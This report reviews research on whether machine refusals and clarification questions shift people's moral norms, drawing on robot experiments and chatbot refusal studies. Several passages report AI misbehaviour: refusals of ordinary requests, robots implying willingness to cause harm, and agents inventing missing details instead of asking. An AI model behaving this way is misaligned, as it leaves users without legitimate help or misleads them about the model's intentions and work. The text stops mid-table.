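# Whether machine refusals shift the moral norms of the people who hear them

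## What it would mean for a refusal to change a moral norm

Chatbots and talking robots refuse some requests because their developers have trained or programmed them to, and the reply often carries a moral judgment about the request. Psychologists, communication researchers and roboticists have taken different approaches to studying how that judgment affects the people who hear it. It might change their moral standards, or it might only stop them from getting what they wanted from that machine. In this report, a *refusal* is a response in which a machine declines to do what someone has asked, with or without a reason. A *moral objection* is a statement by a machine that a requested or described act is wrong, whether or not the machine also refuses.

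The two often come together. In *You Shouldn't Have Asked*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) sent 200 harmful prompts to each of 16 language models. Most of the models gave ethical grounds for refusing, such as harm or illegality, rather than citing their provider's rules or a lack of ability.

Suppose the owner of a small café asks a chatbot to write five glowing reviews under the names of invented customers. The chatbot declines, tells her that fake reviews are wrong and deceive the people who rely on them, and offers to draft a note inviting real customers to post, but she closes the chat.

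The refusal may change her *personal moral judgment*, which is what she thinks is right or wrong, whatever others think. It may change her guess at how many café owners fake their reviews, which is a *descriptive norm*, a belief about what others commonly do. It may also change her guess at how many people would disapprove, which is an *injunctive norm*, a belief about what others approve or disapprove of. Her conduct may change too, if she drops the plan, writes the reviews herself or tries another chatbot. Or the refusal may only lower her opinion of the chatbot.

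*Normative influence* is a change that another party's words or behaviour produce in someone's perceived norms, moral judgments or norm-guided conduct. If the café owner gives up because writing five reviews by hand is tedious, the refusal has changed her conduct but had no normative influence on her, because no norm guided her decision.

A person's opinion of the chatbot falls outside the definition of a norm change, but much of the research on refusals measures it. Nahar, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"*, had 599 people evaluate 18 responses each from a system that refused never, seldom or often. People liked refusals least, even less than false answers, which they rated as less accurate than true ones. They also did not take the refusals as a sign that the system was more careful in its other answers. But the refusals concerned missing or conflicting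 information, and the questionnaire covered satisfaction, accuracy and the system as a whole. The results show how much refusals irritate people, but not whether a moral objection changes anyone's mind about fake reviews, since people sometimes resent a scolding and still accept its point.

### Norms as beliefs about other people

The distinction between descriptive norms (what people do) and injunctive norms (what people approve of) comes from Cialdini, Reno and Kallgren's *A Focus Theory of Normative Conduct* (1990). On their account, a descriptive norm motivates people by giving them information, since something everyone does is probably sensible. An injunctive norm motivates them through the prospect of approval or punishment. The theory is called a "focus" theory because it also holds that a norm steers behaviour mainly when a person's attention is on it.

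In one of their experiments on littering, 139 visitors returning to their cars in a hospital garage passed an accomplice of the experimenters, who either dropped a handbill in front of them or simply walked by. The visitors then found a handbill under their own windscreen wiper. In a garage full of litter, 32% threw it on the ground when the accomplice had walked by, and 54% when the accomplice had littered. In a clean garage, the rate fell from 14% to 6% when the accomplice littered. Neither change was statistically significant alone, but the contrast between them was. The accomplice's littering seems to have drawn people's attention to the floor, where they could see whether others had littered.

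In a later version, the experimenters added an injunctive cue by sweeping the litter into neat piles, which suggested that somebody disapproved of it. With the litter swept, 18% of people littered after the accomplice dropped a handbill, compared with 29% when the accomplice only walked by. With the litter left unswept, the figures were 45% and 33%. FORRT's *Social Norms*, a teaching chapter, describes a 2021 replication by Bergquist and colleagues that did not confirm every detail. The state of the surroundings again mattered, but even a single piece of litter could lead people to break the rule.

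Focus theory implies that a refusal could change what people do without changing what they believe. The café owner may already have thought fake reviews were wrong and just not had it in mind. If the refusal reminded her and she dropped the plan, a questionnaire about her moral views would show no change. The effect of such a reminder might also last a little beyond the chat. In *The Transsituational Influence of Social Norms*, drawing people's attention to the injunctive norm against littering reduced littering in both clean and dirty places, and also in a different place from the one where they were reminded. Drawing attention to the descriptive norm had a much narrower effect. These reminders didn't involve machines, so the findings only give a reason to look for the effect in chatbots.

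The two kinds of norm can also shift in opposite directions. A refusal that sounds well rehearsed might persuade the café owner both that people disapprove of fake reviews and that many people ask for them.

The philosopher Cristina Bicchieri explains why beliefs about other people should have this much pull. According to Bicchieri (2014), in *Norms, Conventions, and the Power of Expectations*, people follow a social norm conditionally and a moral norm unconditionally. Someone can reasonably say that he skipped his dues because nobody pays them. A soldier cannot excuse the killing of prisoners by saying that his comrades did it too. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Norms* (2011) sets out the conditions for a social norm more exactly. A person prefers to comply when she holds two beliefs:

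- an *empirical expectation*, that a sufficiently large part of the relevant group complies in situations of this type;
- a *normative expectation*, that a sufficiently large part of the group expects her to comply, and perhaps will punish her if she doesn't.

These correspond closely to the descriptive and the injunctive norm. Each person has a different threshold for "sufficiently large", so the same small change in perceived disapproval could lead one café owner to act honestly and have no effect on her neighbour.

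Bicchieri reports that people's personal beliefs about what is right often don't correlate with their behaviour, while their beliefs about what their group thinks is right correlate with it more reliably. The robot studies usually measure personal beliefs, by asking participants to rate how morally acceptable an act is (a *permissibility rating*). If she is right, these ratings are a weaker guide to how people will act than their beliefs about their group's views would be.

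Researchers have ways to study the other belief. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a method of Krupka and Weber's in which participants rate how socially appropriate an act is and earn money for matching the most common answer. The payment rewards knowing the norm, whether or not the participant agrees with it. The same entry describes an experiment by Schram and Charness, in which people dividing a sum of money changed their choices after learning what a group of uninvolved people thought they ought to do. So hearing what outsiders think is right can change behaviour, at least when the outsiders are human.

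### Why a machine's words might count

The chatbot's "this is wrong" can work in the same way only if the café owner treats it as coming from somebody whose view is informative. The best-known reason to expect this is the "computers are social actors" (CASA) paradigm, which Nass and colleagues (1996) summarise as the finding that the social rules of human interaction also apply when people interact with computers.

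*The CASA theory no longer applies to desktop computers* (Heyselaar, 2023) describes the founding experiment, a 1994 test of whether people are polite to computers. A computer taught students 20 facts about American culture, gave them a 12-question test, told them all that they had got eight right, and praised its own teaching. The students then rated the computer, either on the same machine or on an identical one in the next room. Those who used the same machine gave it an average of 5.6, and the others gave it 4.5. People give kinder answers than they believe when an interviewer asks about himself, and the students seemed to be doing the same for a computer.

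Each condition had ten students. When Heyselaar repeated the procedure with 132 people, both groups averaged 5.7. She explains this by suggesting that people respond socially to machines only while the machines are new to them. *Generational differences in the strength of the CASA effect* fits this explanation fairly well, since adults aged 43 to 51 showed the effect but those under 30 no longer did.

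The desktop computer in these experiments never used the word "I" and gave no hint of a self or of feelings, whereas chatbots write in the first person. The null result therefore doesn't show that people have stopped responding socially to chatbots. It does undercut the original theory's strongest claim, that the response is automatic and experience cannot erode it. *Talking Past the Machine* (2026) cites evidence that people's politeness towards AI declines during an interaction, and faster than it does between humans. But *The User-In-Context Framework* (2026) points out that the early experiments used single sessions with fixed-rule computers, while today's chatbots adapt to the person and keep a history, which might well strengthen the social response. CASA is therefore not strong evidence for or against a social response to chatbots.

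Being polite to a machine is very different from taking moral instruction from it. In *Language-Capable Robots may Inadvertently Weaken Human Moral Norms* (2019), the roboticists Ryan Blake Jackson and Tom Williams try to connect the two with a "Robots As Social and Moral Agents" hypothesis, modelled on CASA. Its premises are that people already blame robots for bad behaviour much as they blame one another, and that they already treat robots as social partners. If both are true, Jackson and Williams argue, people will treat a robot as a member of the community, and members of a community help to make its norms as well as having to obey them.

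*On Perceived Social and Moral Agency in Natural Language Capable Robots*, a companion paper by Jackson and Williams, distinguishes perceived social agency from perceived moral agency. A self-driving car has perceived moral agency but hardly any social agency, since people argue about whom it should hit but nobody chats with it. Kismet, an expressive robot built at MIT, had social agency but hardly any moral agency, since it could do almost nothing to the world around it. A car might still influence norms, for instance if human drivers copied its following distance, but only passively, whereas a talking robot can object. Their evidence comes mostly from experiments on *clarification requests* (questions that settle what an ambiguous instruction refers to), in which a robot's question about a harmful command made the harm seem more permissible. They concede that they never tested a human asking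 the same question, so the results can't show whether a robot's influence is larger or smaller than a person's.

Alternatively, the café owner may hear the refusal as only a company's policy. *Social Computing* describes a program as a stand-in for the person or group behind it, which would make it reasonable to respond socially to an installation program without thinking of the software as a person. Sundar and Nass (2000), in *Source orientation in human-computer interaction*, tested a version of this idea. Everyone went through the same interaction, but some people were told they were dealing with a computer and others that they were dealing with its programmers. The two groups responded differently, which they shouldn't have done if people always have the programmer in mind. This favours the view that people respond to the computer itself.

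That result involved a desktop computer, though. In a 2011 study summarised in the encyclopedia entry *Computers are social actors*, Hong and Sundar found that people using cloud services judged the system by its remote provider and paid less attention to the machine in front of them. A typical chatbot is a cloud service with a famous company's name on it, so the newer result probably fits it better.

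On the policy reading, a refusal is weak evidence about what customers and other café owners think, though a large company's caution may itself reflect what the public will put up with. The wording could push listeners towards one reading or the other. Li and colleagues distinguish policy-based refusals, in which the model attributes the limit to the provider's rules, from ethics-based refusals, in which it attributes the limit to the act itself and presents the judgment as its own. But they classify what models write, and listeners may interpret a refusal differently. *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues* (2025) treats refusals in general as reflecting values that a system has learned or that its makers programmed in, and a suspicious listener could hear even a heartfelt-sounding objection that way.

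The café owner might also accept the objection completely but think it applies only to machines. *Do people expect different behavior from large language models* (2026) asks whether people hold language models to the same norms as humans when the models act on their behalf. Someone could decide that a chatbot shouldn't write fake reviews and still feel as free as before to write them herself. The robot experiments don't rule this out, because Jackson and Williams asked participants whether the act would be permissible *for the robot*.

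### Compared with what?

Suppose an experimenter asks three groups to rate how permissible fake reviews are, from 1 (completely wrong) to 7 (completely permissible). Everyone then reads the café owner's request. One group sees the chatbot comply, one sees no reply, and one sees it refuse on moral grounds. Then everyone rates fake reviews again.

| What the chatbot did | Mean rating before | Mean rating after |
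|---|---|---|
| Wrote the reviews | 3.0 | 3.9 |
| Gave no reply | 3.0 | 3.4 |
| Refused and objected | 3.0 | 3.2 |

Listeners rated fake reviews 0.7 points less acceptable after a refusal than after compliance, a sizeable difference in support of the norm. The difference was only 0.2 points when the refusal was compared with silence. But people who heard the refusal also rated fake reviews 0.2 points *more* acceptable than they had beforehand.

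Something other than the refusal must be raising the ratings. Discussing rival explanations of their own results, Jackson and Williams suggest that the human's request may make the act seem more acceptable, and so may repeated exposure to the idea. If these add 0.4 points in every group, the refusal lowered the ratings by 0.2. But this assumes that silence is neutral, and it may not be. *Voice in the Machine* (Williams, Matuszek and colleagues, 2023) argues that people may take a robot's weak response to sexism, or its lack of one, as a sign that the offence is minor or even as tacit approval. If silence added 0.2 points in this way, the request and the repetition added only the other 0.2, and the refusal had no effect.

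A control group that rates the act twice and sees an innocent exchange in between can remove the effect of repetition, but not the effect of hearing somebody make the bad request. The right comparison depends partly on who is asking. A developer choosing between a model that refuses and one that complies can use the gap of 0.7 as it stands. But the gap alone doesn't show that refusals *strengthen* norms, since all of it could come from compliance weakening them.

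Studies in this literature often report an *effect size*, here Cohen's d, which is the difference between two groups' average scores divided by the spread of scores within the groups. If the ratings in the table have a standard deviation of 1.4, the difference between refusal and compliance gives d = 0.7 / 1.4 = 0.5, which researchers conventionally call medium. The effect size in Heyselaar's replication was −0.03, which is close to zero.

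A *Bayes factor* is how many times more probable the data are under one hypothesis than under another. Jackson and Williams report 309.6 for their finding on participants' own permissibility ratings, so the data were about 310 times more probable if the robot's question made a difference than if it made none. This is not the probability that the question made a difference, which also depends on how likely that seemed beforehand. A sceptic who began at 100 to 1 against the effect should end at roughly 3 to 1 in favour. A large Bayes factor also doesn't make up for a badly chosen comparison. With enough participants, comparing refusal with compliance in the table above would yield an enormous one, but it would still be unclear which of the two had influenced people.

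## Robot questions that imply permission

The Bayes factor of 309.6 comes from an experiment in which a robot asked which of two computers a person wanted it to knock over, without refusing or objecting. The robots that Jackson and Williams had in mind would never have obeyed an order to knock over a computer, but they would still have asked the question because of how their software processes language.

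### How a robot that would refuse can seem willing

In *A Bayesian Analysis of Moral Norm Malleability during Clarification Dialogues* (2018), Williams, Jackson and Lockshin imagine a person telling a robot to run over Tina. The robot knows of two Tinas, so it asks whether the person means Tina Perez or Tina Ortiz.

Jackson and Williams (2022), in *Enabling Morally Sensitive Robotic Clarification Requests*, trace the order of events inside DIARC, to their knowledge the only robot software that could both reason about morality and make clarification requests:

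1. A speech recogniser turns the person's speech into text, and a parser turns the text into a logical formula with a gap where "Tina" should go.
2. Another component works out what the speaker wants. It treats "Can you get the ball?", for instance, as a request and not as a question about ability.
3. A third component searches for the person or object that fills the gap.
4. If it finds exactly one candidate, the command passes to a goal manager, which checks whether the action is forbidden or would lead to a forbidden state.
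5. If it finds several likely candidates, the robot asks about them at once. The goal manager doesn't see the command until the person has answered.

Designers chose this order for efficiency, and it was harmless in the settings they had in mind. If a robot asks whether someone wants the red cup or the blue cup, it implies only that it is willing to fetch a cup. But when the command is to run over Tina, the robot asks its question before the command reaches the component that forbids running people over.

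Williams and colleagues explain the problem with the question using the philosopher Jürgen Habermas's view that speakers claim, among other things, to be truthful about their intentions. The question suggests that the robot intends to run over one of the Tinas, when its software is only identifying whom the name refers to so that it can finish processing the sentence.

Paul Grice's theory of conversation is one explanation for why listeners would take the question this way. Grice thought that people in a conversation expect one another to cooperate by following certain maxims. The maxim of quantity is to give as much information as the conversation requires and no more, and the maxim of relation is to be relevant (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Paul Grice*). These expectations let people mean more than they say. In an example from Davies (2000), someone asks whether there is another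 pint of milk, and the other person replies that she is going to the supermarket in five minutes. Her reply doesn't literally answer the question, but the listener assumes it is relevant and concludes that the milk has run out and that she will buy some.

Jackson and Williams apply the same reasoning to clarification requests. Suppose a man tells a robot to punch "the student", and the robot asks whether he means Alice or Bob. If the robot would refuse either way, his answer won't change what it does, so the question violates the maxim of relation. The question also asks for more information than the robot needs, which violates the maxim of quantity. A listener who assumes that the robot is following the maxims must therefore conclude that the answer matters, and so that the robot is willing to punch at least one of the two.

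The man picks Alice, and the robot refuses because punching Alice is forbidden. Jackson and Williams point out that this refusal leaves the implied willingness to punch Bob in place and might even strengthen it. If someone believes the robot would punch at least one of the students, and then learns that it won't punch Alice, they should conclude that it would punch Bob. The man might instead decide that he had misread the question, and a broader refusal would make that easier. For the case of the two computers, Jackson and Williams suggest "I cannot damage laboratory equipment", which rules out damage to more than those two machines, but not to everything.

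Grice's maxims explain only why people would misjudge the robot. The question can change their own moral views only if they also take the robot's apparent willingness as a reason to think the act acceptable, as they might take a colleague's. The "Robots As Social and Moral Agents" hypothesis supplies this second step. The experiments therefore measure what people think the robot considers permissible separately from what they consider permissible themselves.

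### The written dialogues of 2018

Williams and colleagues began with 47 Americans from Mechanical Turk, a website that pays people to do small tasks. The participants read that robots should not intentionally damage property. They then imagined a robot with some basic ethical training, standing in front of two computers that were important laboratory equipment, and answered three questions on scales from 1 to 7. Next, they imagined telling the robot to destroy the computer and hearing it ask whether they meant the one on the left or the one on the right. Then they answered the questions again.

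| Question | Mean before | Mean after | Bayes factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is it permissible for the robot to destroy a computer? | 2.4 | 3.8 | 1,069 |
| Does the robot think it is permissible? | 3.1 | 4.6 | 1,319 |
| Would the robot comply? | 4.1 | 5.2 | 1,099 |

People's own permissibility ratings rose by an average of 1.4 points, from fairly clear disapproval to slightly below 4, the neutral midpoint of the scale.

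Because every participant read the same dialogue, any clarification request might have had this effect, or people might have taken the repeated questions as a hint to change their answers. Jackson and Williams (2018) therefore added a control group in *Robot*. Of 60 new participants, 31 imagined telling the robot to destroy the computer and 29 imagined telling it to *inspect* the computer. In both groups, the robot asked whether it should start on the left one or the right one. Ratings rose much more in the "destroy" group. The Bayes factor for this difference was 9,398 for the robot's supposed view and 107 for participants' own views. In a second analysis that adjusted for each person's first rating, the Bayes factor for participants' own views was about 32.

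### The video study

In 2019, Jackson and Williams repeated the experiment with videos of Pepper, a humanoid robot 1.2 metres tall, instead of a written description of an unspecified robot. They recruited 60 people from Mechanical Turk and dropped two who couldn't pick Pepper out of four pictures at the end, leaving two groups of 29.

All participants first watched a 15-second video in which a person asks Pepper whether Dan's experiment is still running. Pepper replies that it has been running all night and gestures towards one of two computers. The video introduced the robot and gave viewers a reason to think that the computers mattered. Participants then rated, from 1 (completely impermissible) to 7 (completely permissible), how permissible it would be for the robot to knock over one of the computers, and how permissible the robot would think it was. Both ratings were low. The 95% credible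 interval, the range that has a 95% chance of containing the true average given the data and the model, was 1.8 to 2.6 for participants' own views and 2.4 to 3.4 for the views they attributed to the robot.

The second video lasted ten seconds. In the control group's version, the person says "Please inspect the computer", and Pepper asks whether it should inspect the one on the left or the one on the right. In the other version, both say "knock over" instead of "inspect". Everyone then answered the same two questions again.

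Jackson and Williams found that participants' own permissibility ratings rose more in the "knock over" group, with a Bayes factor of 309.6 and an estimated effect size of 1.03 standard deviations (95% interval 0.49 to 1.60). The result was almost the same for the view participants attributed to the robot, with a Bayes factor of 331.1 and an estimated effect size of 1.04 (0.45 to 1.61).

These effects are large by the usual conventions, but they are measured in standard deviations of the *changes* in people's ratings, not of the ratings themselves. If most people hardly change their answers, even a small average shift on the scale can count as large. When Jackson and Williams adjusted for the first ratings, the same data gave a Bayes factor of about 3,737 instead of 309.6. Both figures are strong evidence that the groups differed, but the exact value depends too much on the method to carry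 much weight.

The video results also closely matched the earlier ones. Jackson and Williams tested how well the effect sizes that the second text study had made plausible predicted the video data. For participants' own views, the data were about 2,100 times more probable under that prediction than if there was no effect. Among people who had read or watched the bad exchange, the Bayes factor for a difference between text and video was 0.3, so the data were about three times more probable if the two had the same effect.

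Jackson and Williams think this hints that people who watch someone talk to a robot are as susceptible as the person talking, which would be important for robots in shared spaces. But nobody in the text study talked to a robot, so the comparison is between watching a conversation and imagining one.

### Was it the question?

Pepper asked a question in both groups, but the groups heard about different acts, and in each case the person named the act before the robot did. Jackson and Williams concede that the experiment therefore compares entire exchanges, one about a bad act and one about an innocent act, and can't separate the effect of the robot's question from that of the human's request.

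The request itself could have had this effect. The person in the video is polite and seems to belong in the laboratory, so a viewer who hears the request to knock over a computer may well assume that the computer is already broken or that there is some other good reason. Jackson raises this worry in his doctoral thesis, *Agency and Influence* (2022), and answers it by pointing to the low first ratings. But viewers gave those ratings before they heard the request, so the ratings can't show how it affected them. A better answer is his proposal that future experiments take the first rating after the human's request and before the robot's question.

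The text studies have a similar problem. Participants imagined giving the order themselves, and people who imagine ordering the destruction of a computer may also imagine having a reason for it.

The results give this suspicion a little support. If the question works by making the robot seem willing, it should change people's beliefs about the robot more than their own views, since not everyone will let a robot decide what is right. But in the first text study the two moved by almost the same amount, 1.5 and 1.4 points, and in the video study the effect sizes were practically identical. That would make sense if people had concluded that the computer was worthless, because they would then find knocking it over acceptable and expect the robot to as well. However, the second text study fits the researchers' account better, as its evidence of a change was far stronger for the robot's perceived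 view than for participants' own, so the results don't settle the matter.

A later experiment by the same pair, built to test a redesigned robot that refuses, comes closer to isolating the effect of the robot's words. All participants saw a person ask Pepper to steal a cash box. Those who then heard Pepper ask which cash box the person meant rated the theft as more permissible for the robot than those who heard it refuse. The request can't explain that difference, since both groups heard it. But no group saw Pepper stay silent, so the question may have raised the ratings, or the refusal may have lowered them.

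### Which belief changed, and for how long?

Even if the question did cause the shift, participants had rated only what the *robot* may do, not what they may do themselves.

It is also unclear what people inferred. Jackson and Williams suggest that they may have concluded that it is permissible to damage important equipment, that the robot believed the computers weren't important, or that the robot's creator had a good reason to make it capable of knocking computers over. Only the first is clearly a weaker moral norm. The others are beliefs about this robot and this laboratory, and they could raise the ratings without changing anyone's view of vandalism. Jackson and Williams think researchers would need to interview people in person to find out which it was. They therefore hypothesize only that robots weaken the norms people apply "within the current context", a restriction missing from their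 paper's title.

The sample was also small, and the interval from 0.49 to 1.60 runs from a medium effect to a very large one. Williams and colleagues defend small samples by arguing that Bayesian analysis remains valid with few participants, although the conclusions then depend more on its starting assumptions. Their results held up when they varied those assumptions. They also point out that the median Mechanical Turk worker had already completed more than 300 studies, so recruiting more people than necessary worsens the overuse of participants. These points are reasonable, but the estimate is still imprecise.

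Another problem is that experienced participants may guess what the researchers expect. Someone who rates knocking over a computer, watches a person order it, and then sees the same question again has a fairly good idea which rating might change. The control group watched a video about an inspection, so they had no such clue.

Jackson and Williams ask whether the robot's influence would last or would "cease as soon as people leave the room", but their experiment can't answer this because participants gave their second ratings straight after a ten-second video. They state that their findings rest only on what people reported in a survey, and that robots' influence would be much more concerning if it measurably altered behaviour or decisions.

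### Later tests

In 2018, Jackson and Williams planned to repeat the experiment in person "in the near future". Four years later, Jackson was still calling for such work in a thesis. Part of the difficulty is ethical. Jackson and Williams say they used videos in the cash-box experiment because they couldn't ethically require participants to ask a robot for something the participants believed to be immoral. Participants could instead watch an actor make the request in person, but nobody seems to have published that experiment, or an independent laboratory's replication of the original studies. Those studies remain the standard evidence. In 2025, Hanson, Briggs and colleagues cited them in *Stealing Is Wrong... and Too Hard to Pull Off Successfully* for the claim that robots can inadvertently weaken moral norms.

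Several other experiments are similar but test different questions. In *Perceived Agency of a Social Norm Violating Robot*, 80 people each played 30 rounds of rock-paper-scissors with a robot, which in three of the four conditions cheated, cursed or insulted them. They had strong emotional reactions to all three. The experiment was about how people engaged with the robot and perceived it, not whether they came to think cheating was more acceptable. Mott, Smith and colleagues (2025) ran a replication with 200 online participants, but it repeated earlier work on how robots should word their responses to unethical commands.

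Wen, Kim and colleagues measured conduct in *On Further Reflection... Moral Reflections Enhance Robotic Moral Persuasive Capability*. Their 119 participants counted the words "a", "an" and "the" in pages of a book, before and after a robot on video reminded them to do the job properly. Participants who then had to write about what the robot had said made clearly fewer errors the second time, while those who only heard the reminder hardly improved. A reminder is very different from a misleading question, but this result gives little reason to expect one passing remark from a robot to change what people do.

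### When a chatbot asks

Jackson and Williams left open whether voice assistants such as Siri would have the same effect. Grice's reasoning requires only a listener who expects the question to be relevant, so it can also apply when the speaker has no body. If the chatbot asks the café owner whether her five invented customers should praise the coffee or the cakes, she can infer that it is willing to write the reviews.

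DIARC asks clarifying questions because a separate component has to resolve ambiguity before a moral check can run. A chatbot is less likely to ask for that reason, because it usually produces its questions and its refusals with the same language model. Developers can also instruct a model to consider harm before asking for clarification. *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety* (2026) includes instructions for a model to refuse a clearly harmful request without unnecessary clarification, and to ask one question if the request is ambiguous in a way that affects safety.

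Language models also tend to ask too little. *AgentAbstain* (2026) reviews one test in which ten models asked for clarification too seldom, a problem that worsened as the conversation went on, and another in which models acting as agents made up missing details when they should have asked. *Knowing but Not Showing* (2026) reports that models recognise ambiguity but rarely ask about it. When they do ask, the question can closely resemble Pepper's. In the building-block dialogues of *Referential ambiguity and clarification requests* (2025), people rarely asked directly about an ambiguous phrase, while a language model sometimes did so by offering both interpretations. Still, chatbots probably imply approval more often by guessing and going ahead than by asking.

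The content of the question matters too. If the chatbot asks whether the reviews will be based on comments from real customers, the café owner can infer that its help depends on her answer, since the question is relevant only if one of the answers would lead to a refusal. Jackson and Williams planned to study a blunter question, "Do you really want me to knock over a computer?", which they hoped would draw attention to the norm.

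A refusal can also imply permission if it gives the wrong reason. Hanson and colleagues imagine someone asking a robot to fetch a coworker's backpack so that she can guess his laptop password. If the robot replies only that its arm motors are too weak, it may suggest that it sees nothing wrong with the plan and would have helped if it were stronger. Similarly, a chatbot that tells the café owner only that it can't post to review sites lets her think it has no objection to fake reviews.

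## Explicit refusals and judgments of what is permissible

The most direct evidence so far on whether refusals affect moral judgments comes from the cash-box experiment, which compared a robot that refuses to steal with one that asks which box to steal. Jackson and Williams ran it to test a change to the DIARC robot architecture that makes the robot determine what it is permitted to do before it asks what the person meant.

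### A robot that checks before it asks

The new component takes over when a command has more than one possible reading. For each reading, the software copies the robot's model of the world and simulates the command inside the copy, where mistakes have no real consequences. A reading fails if the robot would have to perform a forbidden action or enter a forbidden state. It also fails if the robot couldn't do the task anyway, for instance because it doesn't know how. The software keeps a list of the reasons for failure, and the robot's reply depends on how many readings survive:

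- If several survive, the robot asks which of them the person meant and leaves out the ones that failed.
- If only one survives, the robot announces that it assumes the person meant that one, and starts work.
- If none survives, the robot explains why it can't act on any of them, and waits.

Jackson and Williams demonstrate this with a simulated robot facing a red notebook, a green notebook, a plastic vase and a fragile vase. Its rules forbid it to destroy anything or to fetch the fragile vase, perhaps because the vase might break. When someone tells it to get the notebook, it asks which one. With the old software, it would have asked the same question when told to destroy the notebook, but the new software makes it reply that it can't destroy either one because destroying is forbidden. "Get the vase" has one permissible reading, so the robot says it is assuming the plastic vase is meant,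 adds that it can't get the fragile one, and goes to fetch the plastic one.

That assumption gives people the benefit of the doubt, and it will sometimes be wrong. Jackson and Williams accept this because the action has already passed the moral check, so a mistake usually results in something minor, such as an unwanted plastic vase. Where mistakes would be more serious, they suggest the robot ask for confirmation first. They are less sure what it should do when a command has dozens of forbidden readings and only one innocent one, since the innocent one is then a less plausible guess. A command as vague as "Take the thing to the place" might also have thousands of readings, too many to simulate.

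The order in which a robot checks for reasons to refuse can affect which reason people hear. *Towards Responsibly Non-Compliant Machines* (2026) describes an older scheme by Briggs and Scheutz, in which a robot checks, in order, whether it knows how to do a task, is physically able to do it, can do it right now, is obliged by its social role to do it, and would violate a norm by doing it. If a robot stopped at the first failed check and was too weak to carry a stolen backpack, it would cite its lack of strength and never consider the theft.

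### The cash-box experiment

Jackson and Williams recruited 81 Americans from Mechanical Turk and dropped one who couldn't identify the robot afterwards. In the video, a person arrives at an office, greets the robot, Pepper, and learns that nobody else is in yet. The person sits down, remarks that anyone working alone deserves a bonus, and asks Pepper to steal the cash box. One group heard Pepper ask whether the person meant the green box or the red box. The other group heard Pepper say that it "cannot steal the green cash box because 'steal' is forbidden action", and the same about the red one. The grammar is clumsy because Jackson and Williams used the exact sentences that the old and new software produced.

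Participants then rated, on a continuous scale, how morally permissible it would be for the robot to comply and how permissible the robot would think it was. Those who heard the refusal gave lower ratings on both, with Bayes factors of 18.7 for their own views and about 12,924 for the view they attributed to the robot. They also found the refusal a more appropriate response than the question (Bayes factor 7,691) and thought the robot that refused was more intelligent (798).

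A Bayes factor of 18.7 is fairly strong evidence, but far weaker than the 309.6 in the earlier video study. A sceptic who began at 100 to 1 against an effect would still put the odds at about 5 to 1 against. The 18.7 also comes from a one-tailed test, which covers only differences in the direction the researchers predicted. When the data clearly fall in that direction, a one-tailed test gives nearly twice the Bayes factor of a two-tailed test.

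Jackson and Williams don't report effect sizes, but the Bayes factors can be used to estimate them roughly. If each group had about 40 people and the statistics program used its default settings, the groups differed by around d = 0.65 in their own views and d = 1.1 in the views they attributed to the robot. In the earlier video study the two effects were almost identical, which raised the suspicion that viewers had simply decided the computers were worthless. In this study both groups heard the same request, and their beliefs about the robot's view differed more than their own views did. We would expect this if Pepper's words caused the difference and Pepper's apparent opinion only partly influenced viewers' own.

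### Strengthening a norm or not weakening it

Let *c* be the average rating people would give if they heard the request and Pepper did nothing. If the question changes that average by *q* and the refusal changes it by *r*, the group that heard the question averages *c* + *q* and the group that heard the refusal averages *c* + *r*. The difference between them is *q* − *r*.

The experiment measures only that difference. A one-point gap on the seven-point scale could come entirely from the question or entirely from the refusal. Both might also have raised the ratings, the question by 1.5 points and the refusal by 0.5. A refusal could raise them if it sounded well rehearsed and people inferred that others often ask robots to steal.

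Asking everyone to rate the theft beforehand wouldn't fix this. If those first ratings averaged *b*, the experimenters would know that one group had moved by (*c* − *b*) + *q* and the other by (*c* − *b*) + *r*, but they still wouldn't know *c* − *b*, the effect of hearing the request and rating the same act twice. They could measure *c* directly with a group that sees Pepper do nothing. With random assignment, comparing the other groups with that one gives *q* and *r*, even without first ratings. First ratings would make the estimates more precise and show whether people ended up stricter than they began, which is the most natural meaning of "reinforcing" a norm.

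Jackson and Williams conclude that their approach "reinforced the norm of not stealing, or at least avoided weakening" it. The evidence better supports the second, more cautious claim. In their earlier studies, ratings rose after the robot's question. If even part of that rise came from the question itself, it could account for the whole difference in this study.

Another difficulty is that participants again rated what was permissible *for the robot*, just after it had announced that stealing was forbidden to it. If they believed Pepper, they had a new reason to think that complying would be wrong for Pepper, just as leaving a post is wrong for a guard but not for other people. They would have learned nothing about whether the person at the desk could take the money. Pepper also called stealing forbidden, not wrong, so viewers could have thought it was describing a rule that somebody had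 given it.

### Do chatbots shape users' ethical judgments?

*Let Them Down Easy!* (Zheng, Hu and colleagues, 2025), a much larger study of chatbots, concludes that users' ethical judgments are "not fixed, but shaped by model behavior". This seems to answer whether machine refusals shift people's moral norms. The study's 480 American participants evaluated eight responses each, for 3,840 evaluations in all.

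Participants didn't write their own requests. They read an innocent-sounding question together with a motive to imagine having. For example, someone asking how to light a fire without matches might be a camper learning survival skills, or a criminal who expects to have evidence to destroy. The chatbot then gave one of five replies, which Zheng and colleagues had generated in advance:

- a *direct refusal*, with no reason;
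- an *explanation-based refusal*, with a reason;
- a *redirection*, which declines but offers safer information on a related topic;
- *partial compliance*, a vague and general answer that never mentions holding anything back;
- *full compliance*.

In half of the design, the chatbot fully answered questions asked with harmless motives and gave one of the other four replies to those asked with harmful motives. In the other half, it did the reverse.

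After each reply, participants answered ten questions on seven-point scales, including "How appropriate was the chatbot's response from an ethical standpoint?" The type of reply explained about 22% of the variation in these ratings, and the motive explained 0.04%. Zheng and colleagues infer that models' behavior strongly shapes users' beliefs about how models should behave.

These ratings don't show that the chatbot changed people's standards, because participants rated different replies. To show that, the researchers would have to give people different replies and then ask them all to judge the same thing. Participants were also asked whether the chatbot *should* have complied, which is closer, but the regression behind the claim predicts the appropriateness ratings instead. Even the "should" question is about the chatbot's duties, and participants didn't have to say whether burning evidence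 is wrong.

People's existing standards also seem to have mattered more than the 0.04% suggests. Adding up the published regression coefficients for each combination of reply and motive gives roughly these average ratings of ethical appropriateness:

| Reply | Harmless motive | Harmful motive |
|---|---|---|
| Full compliance | 6.1 | 5.8 |
| Partial compliance | 5.5 | 5.2 |
| Explanation-based refusal | 4.2 | 4.8 |
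| Redirection | 4.1 | 4.4 |
| Direct refusal | 3.1 | 4.1 |

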